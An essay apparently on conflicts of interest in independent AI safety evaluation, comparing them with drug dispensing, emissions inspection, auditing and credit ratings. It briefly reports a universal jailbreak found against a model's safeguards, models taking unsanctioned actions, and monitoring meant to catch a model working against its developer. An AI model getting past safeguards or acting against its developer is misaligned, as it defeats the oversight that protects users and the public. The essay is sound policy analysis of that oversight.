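Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly over the scope of the assessment. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen also said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

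The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because Meinke described what OpenAI was offering and Chen stressed that it was only the beginning. A better test is to compare the offer with OpenAI's own announcement, which promised Apollo, for the first stage alone, "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (copies of a model saved partway through training), along with monitoring systems and records of flagged behavior. "Selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion, but "models" is plural, and monitoring is not part of training. OpenAI also limited the first phase of METR's work to a single training run, so it could have stated a similar limit for Apollo. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo was getting less than OpenAI had announced.

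Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo, adding that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was supposed to test. A calculation shows why scope matters. Suppose a company's models have a 30% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, which would show up in only one of four equally likely areas. An evaluator that examines the right area finds the fault 80% of the time.

| Areas examined | Chance of a hidden fault after a clean result |
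|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One | 26% |
| Two | 20% |
| All four | 8% |

A clean report on one area should barely reassure anyone, yet it would let the company announce that outside experts had looked for problems and found none. Apollo therefore has a strong reason to object before the work starts rather than in a footnote to its final report.

Apollo also knew it was accepting a compromise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. An evaluator in that position can refuse and learn nothing, or accept and hope to negotiate better terms. If it accepts, the developer benefits from its reputation from the first day, while the access may come later or not at all. Apollo's main leverage was the ability to complain in public, and Chen's reply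 suggests that doing so has negative consequences for the evaluator.

The talks were continuing on December 5, and OpenAI could still widen access. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on a developer for fees or for approval of its staff. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute published unflattering findings about unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Developers have also given government testers a good deal of access. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access at several stages of development.

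But the developer still controls the timetable. When the institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way around them, in six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute wasn't able to verify the final version, and complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI may have been right, but it was certifying a fix to a model it wanted to sell, and the institute, the most independent party in the process, had not confirmed that the fix worked.

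Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted oversight led by the US government, arguing that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The British institute is evidence that a government can acquire both, but it is unclear whether the United States will try. The White House prefers a voluntary framework, and one official told Curi that the companies understand what it requires and should first agree among themselves on what they want. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, replied that the companies' efforts are good but depend only on their goodwill.

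### Who evaluates the evaluators

Some evaluators have a version of the conflict of interest that dual suppliers have. Apollo sells a monitoring product called Watcher, and one of its tasks at OpenAI is to judge whether monitoring would catch a model that worked against its developer. A finding that existing monitoring is weak could help sell Watcher, but so could a good relationship with OpenAI, which would give Apollo a reason to report more favorable results. Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analyzing how AI agents behave. Goodfire uses its own platform in its work for OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, so it evidently values its independence, but the sum shows how much money a developer can offer an evaluator.

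Evaluators that sell products can defend the practice with the same argument developers make for their own security tools, which is that people who build monitoring software know how monitoring fails. A rule against selling anything would exclude many of the people who are best at evaluation, and it would leave evaluators more dependent on donors.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mainly criticizes the donors behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. Bak-Coleman argues that many of these organizations grew with money linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its supporters fear an AI catastrophe. Some of the wealthy people who fund the charities behind the evaluators have also invested in AI companies, and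 staff move between the charities, the evaluators and the companies. A METR board member was previously a founding advisor at Transluce, and the chief executive of Guidelight, another forum member, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies had paid for the groups that inspect those companies.

Curi found that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That addresses the simplest concern but doesn't establish when talks about the appointment began.

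Under METR's demanding conflict of interest policy, staff should write down the details of any possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is close to the Institute of Medicine's approach, since it concerns the risk of influence and not proof of it. The Forum's letter calls on developers to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. These measures are sensible for individuals but do less about Bak-Coleman's complaint, which concerns a whole field. If most evaluators share the same few funders, the public will still hear from only one circle of people, even if each evaluator passes a test about its own staff.

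Bak-Coleman documents connections but not biased results, and the ties could bias evaluations in different directions. A funder with investments in AI companies might prefer mild findings, while an evaluator who fears catastrophe might believe alarming ones too readily. These pressures won't neatly cancel out. METR's report on Anthropic and Apollo's dispute with OpenAI suggest that at least these two evaluators are willing to annoy the companies that give them access. These examples are weaker evidence of whether either would publish a finding that made the dangers of AI look small.

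Evaluators without such ties are hard to find. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the leading developers are well placed to judge those developers' models. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. These companies have the expertise, but they would have a conflict of interest too, because they gain when a rival's model gets a bad verdict. Few developers would open their systems to a competitor anyway.

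### Models that grade models

A small team cannot read a large number of transcripts in six weeks, so evaluators often have one AI model grade the output of another. This recreates the conflict of interest in the grading, because a developer may use its own model as the grader, and a model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, compared how models and people judged pairs of answers to the same questions. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 didn't favor its own answers, and the judges also favored some other models. The researchers thought their data were too limited to establish that models are biased toward their own answers.

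In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models favor their own writing because they recognize it. They asked models to judge summaries of news articles and to identify their own. GPT-4 identified its own about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained two weaker models to recognize their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew correspondingly. Hiding an author's name is therefore not enough to prevent this bias if the grader can recognize the style. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the size of the effects may have changed.

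A larger test doesn't correct a grader's bias toward the model it is built on. Suppose two models are equally good, and a grader built on one of them picks that model in 60% of comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, that model will have about 600 wins. Chance alone would almost never produce that result, so the false lead looks like a firm finding, and more comparisons make it look firmer. People have to regrade some of the work to expose the error. In a random sample of 400 comparisons, they would split the wins about evenly, while the grader would give around 240 to the model it is built on.

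## Industries that separate the inspector from the seller

Structural separation bars one firm from holding two conflicting roles. It is meant to remove the reason for bias before a grader gives its verdicts, whereas checking the grader's work can expose bias only afterward. Such a rule might bar doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, or garages from repairing the cars whose exhaust they test.

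Credence goods theory supports separating the inspector from the seller, but separation rules have had mixed results. Some left loopholes that firms quickly used, and others removed a source of income when something else was swaying the expert.

### Prescribing and selling drugs

Until 1997, most doctors in Taiwan sold the drugs they prescribed. The public insurer paid them a fixed price for each drug. They bought the drugs from manufacturers for much less and kept the difference. More than 95% of clinic visits ended with a prescription.

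In March 1997 the government began to phase in a rule that stopped clinics from selling drugs. After doctors protested, it exempted any clinic that employed a pharmacist on its premises. These clinics paid the pharmacist a salary and kept the drug profits, so their doctors had as much reason to prescribe as before.

Insurance claims from the first four cities show how much the exemption mattered. The table compares claims from the three months before the rule took effect with claims from three months soon after.

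| Cities and clinics | Visits without a prescription | Drug spending per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei and Kaohsiung, no pharmacist | 4.7% → 20.9% | $3.21 → $2.88 |
| Taipei and Kaohsiung, own pharmacist | 1.6% → 3.2% | $3.34 → $3.33 |
| Chia-yi and Taichung, no pharmacist | 3.9% → 32.6% | $3.44 → $2.29 |
| Chia-yi and Taichung, own pharmacist | 1.8% → 3.4% | $3.58 → $3.68 |

Drug spending per visit at clinics without a pharmacist fell by 12% in the first pair of cities and 36% in the second, relative to two cities where the rule did not yet apply. Spending at clinics with a pharmacist hardly changed. Almost no clinic had employed a pharmacist before the reform, but more than 60% did afterward.

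The reform did not measurably reduce the total cost of a visit, even at clinics without a pharmacist. The insurer had raised doctors' consultation fee by about $0.80 a visit, or a quarter of the average drug bill, to make the reform acceptable to them, so drug spending had to fall by more than a quarter before the insurer saved anything. Doctors did not appear to make up their lost income by ordering more tests or seeing patients more often.

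Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, followed the reform across the country until the end of 2000 and found a smaller effect. Drug spending fell by about 7% at clinics that stayed without a pharmacy. But 38% of the clinics that had no pharmacy before the reform added one, and these were the busier clinics. Nationwide, drug spending fell by only 1.7%.

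The early figures probably overstate the lasting effect, since they cover a few cities and a short period. In Taipei and Kaohsiung, the reduction in drug spending was already smaller after nine months than after three. The comparison is rough, however, because the two datasets give different starting points. Chen and colleagues report that 35% of clinics nationwide had their own pharmacy before the reform, compared with almost none in the first cities.

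A doctor and a pharmacist who work together might also give better care, much as a model's developer might build a better defense. But Chen and colleagues found that patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were no better at keeping up with their medication when the clinic had its own pharmacy, and that such clinics were no better at preventing medical complications. Taiwan therefore seems to have lost little medical knowledge by separating the roles.

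It did need many more pharmacists. Their number rose from about 24,000 to more than 40,000 between 1997 and 2001, and their average pay tripled to $1,870 a month. Some of that money supported independent pharmacies, but some was spent on getting around the rule.

A few doctors may have concealed their ownership of a pharmacy. Chen and colleagues describe "gateway pharmacies", which a clinic's doctors own but register in a pharmacist's name, and cite an estimate that 3.6% of clinics used one in 2000. In *Application of Concentration Ratios to Analyze the Phenomenon of "Next-Door" Pharmacy*, Chen, Chou and Hwang (2006) identified 811 clinics that relied on a single pharmacy to fill practically all the prescriptions they sent out. This could be innocent, because patients often choose the nearest pharmacy, but a pharmacist who gets most of their work from one clinic is poorly placed to question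 its prescriptions.

South Korea banned doctors from dispensing drugs in 2000. According to *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, doctors then prescribed fewer drugs overall and fewer antibiotics for viral illnesses, which antibiotics cannot cure. *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics* reports that the government raised doctors' fees by as much as 44% to settle a strike over the ban.

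A ban can also remove a useful incentive. *Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* used insurance claims from the canton of Zurich, where some doctors sell drugs and others do not. The results fit the expectations that doctors who sell drugs prescribe more of them, and that they choose cheaper generics more often because they know the prices and can earn a higher markup on them.

US law has a gap much like Taiwan's. The Stark Law of 1989 stops doctors from referring patients on public insurance to outside laboratories or scanning centers that the doctors own, but it allows them to provide the same services in their offices. Chen and colleagues report that 27% of physician groups expanded in-office scanning over the following two decades. Better scanners may explain part of this growth, but the law gave doctors another reason to buy their own.

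### Testing cars and repairing them

A garage that both tests and repairs cars has an incentive to fail sound cars so it can sell repairs, and to pass polluting ones so it can keep customers. Drivers rarely complain about a false pass, because the exhaust mostly harms other people.

In the mid-1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up cars to fail emissions inspections and took them to 75 stations in four states where independent garages did the testing. According to Resources' *Vehicle Emissions Inspection and Maintenance*, 69% of the stations passed them. The EPA responded in 1992 with a rule that strongly favored stations that test cars but don't repair them in 83 heavily polluted areas.

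EPA's *Final I/M Regulation* (1996), a later version of the rule, bars the owners and employees of test-only stations from repairing cars, selling or leasing them, or selling parts. With narrow exceptions, they also may not recommend a particular repairer. A state that let garages both test and repair cars received only half the usual credit for the main tests toward its clean-air target, unless it could prove that its garages did better.

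In *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (1998), the economist Thomas Hubbard studied records of individual inspections in California, where garages could both inspect and repair cars. He found that the temptation to please customers was stronger than the temptation to sell repairs, and that inspectors tended to help cars pass. They could warm up the engine before the test or check the equipment under the hood leniently. This help cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. The exception was newer cars at dealerships, where a warranty covered the repair and the driver had less to lose from failing.

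*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to an inspection station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, a station that failed one more car each month lost about $47 a month in profit from inspections, so failing that car was worthwhile only if the repair earned more than $47 in profit.

A test-only vehicle inspection station has no repair income, so it loses future business when it fails a car and gains nothing in return. Barring it from repairs removes its financial reason to invent faults, but also its only financial reason to report real ones. An AI evaluator that sells only evaluations can have a similar problem if developers choose which evaluator to hire.

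Experience in Chile suggests that the problem is serious. Inspection stations there may not repair cars, sell parts or even advertise. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) analyzed more than 15 million inspections of older cars and found that when the government let another station into a local market, the chance of passing at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the exhaust test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected only about half as many polluting cars as before.

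The effect was largest where there had previously been only one station. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new station opened, which suggests that existing stations were building a reputation for leniency. Local air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived. That is a surprisingly large effect for one more inspection station, and Barahona and colleagues cite research from California that found repairing cars that had failed inspection had no measurable effect on air quality.

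The Chilean results make American comparisons harder to interpret. Many test-only programs in the United States were centralized, with a government or a single contractor running a few large stations. Unlike competing garages, these stations don't sell repairs and have little need to compete for drivers. If they catch more dirty cars, the lack of competition may be the reason. The EPA nevertheless treated independent test-only stations as equivalent to a centralized program.

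The evidence for the EPA's 50% figure was also disputed. GAO's *Limited New Data on Inspection and Maintenance Program's Effectiveness* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, found no consensus among later studies. The RAND Corporation saw no evidence that California needed to separate the two jobs, and another California study found little difference between the two kinds of program. The lead researcher of an Atlanta study thought a penalty of 35% to 45% would be fairer there. The EPA questioned the California studies' methods. A court had upheld the agency's rule in 1994.

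Congress ended the automatic penalty in 1995. The EPA removed it from its regulations five years later, according to the Federal Register (2000), but kept the right to judge each state's program on its results. Missouri's environmental agency still thought test-and-repair programs were prone to fraud. Car dealers, many of whom repair cars, welcomed the change.

An expert committee said in the National Academies' *Vehicle Inspection and Maintenance Programs* that it could not find a rigorous comparison of fraud in networks that separate testing from repair and networks that combine them. When the jobs are separate, a car can fail its test, go to a garage for repair and then fail the retest, which the committee called the "ping-pong" effect. A garage could avoid this by buying its own test equipment, but it could not charge for official tests to recover the cost. Some states compromise by requiring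 the first test at a test-only station and letting the garage that repairs the car do the retest.

California now relies more on measuring smog inspectors' performance than on separating them from repairers. In 2013 its Bureau of Automotive Repair began to certify both test-only stations and stations that also do repairs if they meet standards for how well they inspect. The bureau's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025) shows that certified test-only stations carried out 6.4 million first tests, compared with 3.0 million at certified stations that also do repairs. The California Health and Safety Code still bars a test-only station from referring drivers to a repairer in which it has a financial interest.

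Performance measures have to be hard to manipulate because inspectors adapt. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) studied a state that tightened its exhaust limits. More than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately, which genuine repairs could not explain.

A station's other business and its management also affect how strict it is. Hubbard found that chain stores failed more cars than independent garages, and that stations with more inspectors were stricter, since each employee gained less from the customers that leniency brought in. Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, used millions of emissions tests to show that some combinations of services and forms of management reduce leniency. An inspector that also sells other products is therefore not always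 the most lenient.

### Auditing and consulting

Company auditors face a similar pressure to please the client, with much more money at stake. Investors rely on the auditor's check of a company's published accounts, but the company pays the fee. By the late 1990s, the largest accounting firms also earned a great deal from consulting for companies they audited. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

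Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an auditor from selling certain services to a public company while auditing it. These include bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and running the company's internal audit, all of which the auditor would later have to check. Auditors may still sell the company other services, such as tax advice, if the board's audit committee approves them in advance.

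The ban applies to each client separately, so an accounting firm can keep a large consulting business by advising companies it doesn't audit. But a firm that hopes to win a valuable consulting contract from a company later may be reluctant to take on that company's audit now.

The European Union bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit and caps their fees for the rest. The cap applies to auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Once an auditor has sold permitted services to such a client for three years in a row, its fees for them in the next year may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those three years. If the client paid €0.9 million, €1 million and €1.1 million for its audits, the auditor could sell it up to €700,000 of other services in the fourth year. The cap limits how much an auditor can gain by pleasing the client, but a higher audit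 fee raises the limit.

Researchers disagree about how much harm consulting did before these rules. *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found worse reporting at companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor. These companies were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts, and they had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that a statistical model can't explain by the company's ordinary business.

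DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied going-concern opinions in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002). An auditor must include this warning in its report when it doubts that a company will survive the next year. Among companies in financial trouble, those that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were no less likely to get the warning.

Both results could be right. Suppose a company expects 2% of its customers not to pay and the auditor thinks 3% is more realistic. The auditor can accept the lower number, and few people will ever know. But if the auditor leaves out a going-concern warning and the company fails a few months later, investors may sue, and other clients will hear about it. An auditor with a valuable consulting contract may therefore give way on small judgments but not on one that could ruin it.

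The accruals result is also less secure, because fast growth may lead a company both to need more consulting and to have unusual accruals, without any leniency from its auditor. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew argued in 2003 that the link depended on how researchers measured accruals, and they found no systematic evidence of harm after adjusting for company performance. The going-concern result is limited too, because an auditor that is strict about likely bankruptcies could still be lenient toward healthy clients.

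It is also hard to isolate the ban's effect, because the same law, Sarbanes-Oxley, created a new regulator for auditors and made chief executives certify their company's accounts. Even without a consulting contract, an auditor depends on the client for its audit fee.

Separation reduces the choice of suppliers in auditing because four firms audit most of the largest companies. A multinational might use one of them as its auditor, a second to design its financial systems and a third for its internal audit. If it then wanted a new auditor, only the fourth could start without the company first ending another contract. The ban also duplicates work, since an auditor that had built the client's financial system would already know where mistakes were likely, while another firm has to find out.

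A full split between audit and consulting firms would be harder still. EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, planned to separate the two businesses worldwide but gave up in 2023 after its US leaders objected. A major disagreement was over which business would get the tax specialists, since auditors need them to check accounts and consultants need them to advise clients.

### Degrees of independence in inspection and certification

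Governments often want inspectors to be independent but can't insist on complete separation, because much of the expertise is in the companies that make and use the equipment. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organizations that inspect things such as elevators, boilers and cargo, deals with this by defining three types of inspection body.

| Type | Whom it inspects for | What it has to keep separate |
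|---|---|---|
| A | Outside customers | The organization may not design, make, supply, install, own, use or maintain the kind of item it inspects |
| B | Only the organization it belongs to | A separate department inspects, and its staff do none of those other jobs |
| C | Its own organization, outside customers or both | The same person may not do one of those other jobs and inspect the same item |

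A power company that inspects its own boilers could use a type B department, whose engineers know the boilers well but work for the owner. A manufacturer that also inspects boilers for others could be type C. A regulator can require type A where a mistake would endanger the public and accept type B or C where inside knowledge matters more. Anyone who relies on an inspection can also tell from the inspector's type how independent it is.

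A boiler maker can't meet the type A standard simply by setting up a separate inspection company, because common owners must have no ability to influence the inspections. But type A status doesn't remove the pressure to please customers. Chile's car inspection stations only do inspections, yet they became more lenient when they had to compete.

ISO/IEC 17065:2012 covers organizations that certify products. A certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, and it may not offer consulting to its certification clients. These bans also apply to the rest of the certifier's company and to other companies under its control. The certifier also may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper if the client hired a particular consultant, since it could use such a suggestion to sell its influence through a partner.

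Staff can move between the two roles, so the standard also restricts individuals. Someone who has advised a client on a product must wait a set period, often two years, before taking part in the decision to certify it.

The certifier can explain which requirement a product failed and why, but can't advise the client on redesigning it. A small manufacturer may have to hire a consultant to work out what the certifier's engineer could have explained in ten minutes. This drawback is easier to accept when many consultants know the technology than when few people do.

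### When separation works

Separation achieves less when many firms are exempt, especially the largest ones. In the first four Taiwanese cities, just under two-thirds of clinics employed a pharmacist after the reform and were therefore exempt. These were mostly the busier clinics, and they handled roughly 80% of visits, judging by the number of clinics of each size. Even if separation cut drug spending by 36% wherever it applied, a rule that reached only a fifth of visits would have reduced the total by about 7%.

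The people in the two roles also need to share what they know with little effort, which is why prescribing and selling drugs are easier to separate than testing and repairing cars. An auditor's understanding of a client's financial system is even harder to pass on, so more of it is lost when the roles are separated.

The rule needs enough independent suppliers before it takes effect. According to Chen and colleagues, Taiwan's insurer waited until a village had at least one independent pharmacy for every 500 residents. Without such a condition, patients could have lost their only convenient source of medicine. An industry with four main suppliers can't meet a similar condition by waiting, since new suppliers may take decades to grow.

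Finally, separation works better when the customer wants an accurate answer. Most patients want the right drug, so removing the doctor's profit leaves little pressure for a wrong prescription. But companies usually want a clean audit and most drivers want to pass inspection, so pressure for a lenient result remains. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend giving each local inspection market to a single station through competitive bidding, or assigning drivers to stations so that they can't freely choose the most lenient one. Inspections might take longer with a single station, but Barahona and colleagues estimate that this would add less than 7%, or about $3, to what an inspection costs a driver.

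## Industries that change who chooses and pays

Chile's car inspectors had no repair business, yet they grew lenient when drivers could choose among them. A payer rule addresses the pressure to be lenient by changing who chooses, assigns or pays whoever gives the verdict, so that a favorable verdict no longer helps win the next contract. Unlike structural separation, it leaves firms in their existing roles.

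The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers ran an old system and a reformed one side by side.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under a 1996 court order, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, although an auditor could lose its license for a false report and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

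Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, placed 233 of them at random under new rules, and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the report said.
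- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Toward the end of the trial, the engineers repeated readings at some factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had reported most factories at 75% to 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean.

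| Factories | Auditors' readings just within the limit | Engineers' readings just within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors under the new rules still reported far more readings just within the limit than the engineers found, so some dishonesty or carelessness remained.

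Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group.

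The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### What the trial can and cannot credit

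Because Duflo and colleagues assigned factories at random, the trial is good evidence that the package as a whole worked. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new ones.

The trial can't establish how much each part contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors working under the old rules also seem to have become more accurate after the engineers checked one of their factories.

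Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. In an invented example, a factory would pay a bribe of 30,000 rupees for a false report, and an auditor caught cheating would lose future work worth 200,000. With a 20% chance of a re-check, the expected loss from cheating is 40,000, which is more than the bribe, so the auditor should refuse. Without re-checks, the factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, who would risk almost nothing by accepting. Re-checks are also weaker without random assignment, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers.

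The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial did not settle who should fund it. They estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 more per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but they called these figures far from definitive.

### How much of the package governments adopted

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, after a court had agreed, but it left out an important part. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organization that supported the trial, reports that the regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees but had not begun on-site re-checks by 2019. Its officials read through the audit reports instead, which can reveal a missing page but not a plausible invented number. They gave no reason, though 3ie suggests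 that staffing, money or the influence of existing auditors may have held them back. Gujarat's present system therefore can't be credited with the trial's 80% reduction in false reports.

India's national government has since moved in the same direction. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment and bar auditors from auditing projects whose environmental impact assessments they prepared. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they include audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's functions, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in transparency and in who holds authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Nine months later, in late May 2026, the National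 Productivity Council, which runs the scheme, was not yet taking auditors' applications.

Italy introduced random assignment of auditors with fewer other changes. Professional auditors review every Italian town's budget, and until a 2011 reform the mayor in effect chose them and could reappoint them for a second three-year term. Under the reform, the interior ministry's local offices draw auditors by lot. The reform didn't change auditors' tasks or the national rules that keep their pay within narrow limits. Towns switched at different times between 2012 and 2015, as existing auditors' terms ended, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

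Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% got a second term. After it, both figures fell to about 1% or less. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by pursuing owners who had been avoiding it, and did not cut spending.

The loss of local knowledge seems to have done little harm. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the lottery picked an auditor who had never worked for a town before. Larger towns, which had to have experienced auditors, also improved, so newcomers explain only part of the gains. Distance also mattered, since the gains came from towns whose auditor lived at least an hour away.

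Vannutelli measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of audit reports. Italian auditors also advise the towns they audit, so some of the gain may have come from tougher advice. The reform was unwelcome enough that in December 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies used to earn their money from investors, who bought the ratings to decide which bonds to hold. The two largest agencies later began charging the issuers instead, the companies that borrow by selling the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

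The four-year gap allows a natural comparison because both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examines corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

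S&P raised its ratings by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better grade, which made the conflict of interest greater. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

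However, higher ratings can be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. An issuer that pays for a rating may also give the agency more information, which could make the rating both higher and more accurate.

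Investors also have a stake in the ratings they pay for. Many banks and insurers have to hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so they benefit when a bond that pays a high interest rate also gets a good rating. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency that charged investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Returning to investor-paid ratings could therefore replace one source of bias with another.

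US authorities have tried to weaken the link between ratings and fees. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies requiring issuers to pay up front. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee over a grade it dislikes, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further for structured finance products, which bundle together loans such as mortgages. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies had given top ratings to many of these products that later failed. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to study a system for assigning rating agencies so that issuers could not choose their own. After the study, the SEC had to create such a system, but only as it judged necessary or appropriate for the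 public interest or investors.

That condition allowed the SEC to choose an alternative. In December 2012 it sent Congress a report with three options, according to the law firm Orrick: assigning agencies, changing an existing disclosure program, or finding other ways to pay for ratings. It recommended a roundtable as the next step. It worried, among other things, that issuers could hire extra agencies alongside the assigned one to seek a better rating. In 2014 the SEC adopted rules that keep sales staff out of rating decisions and make agencies disclose more about their past accuracy, but still let issuers choose and pay their agencies.

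### Britain's gambling levy

Britain has changed the rules for funding work on gambling harm. Gambling companies used to fund research, education and treatment through voluntary contributions, and they chose how much to give and which approved organizations to give it to. Researchers who published findings the companies disliked, and clinics that criticized the industry, had reason to worry about losing donations.

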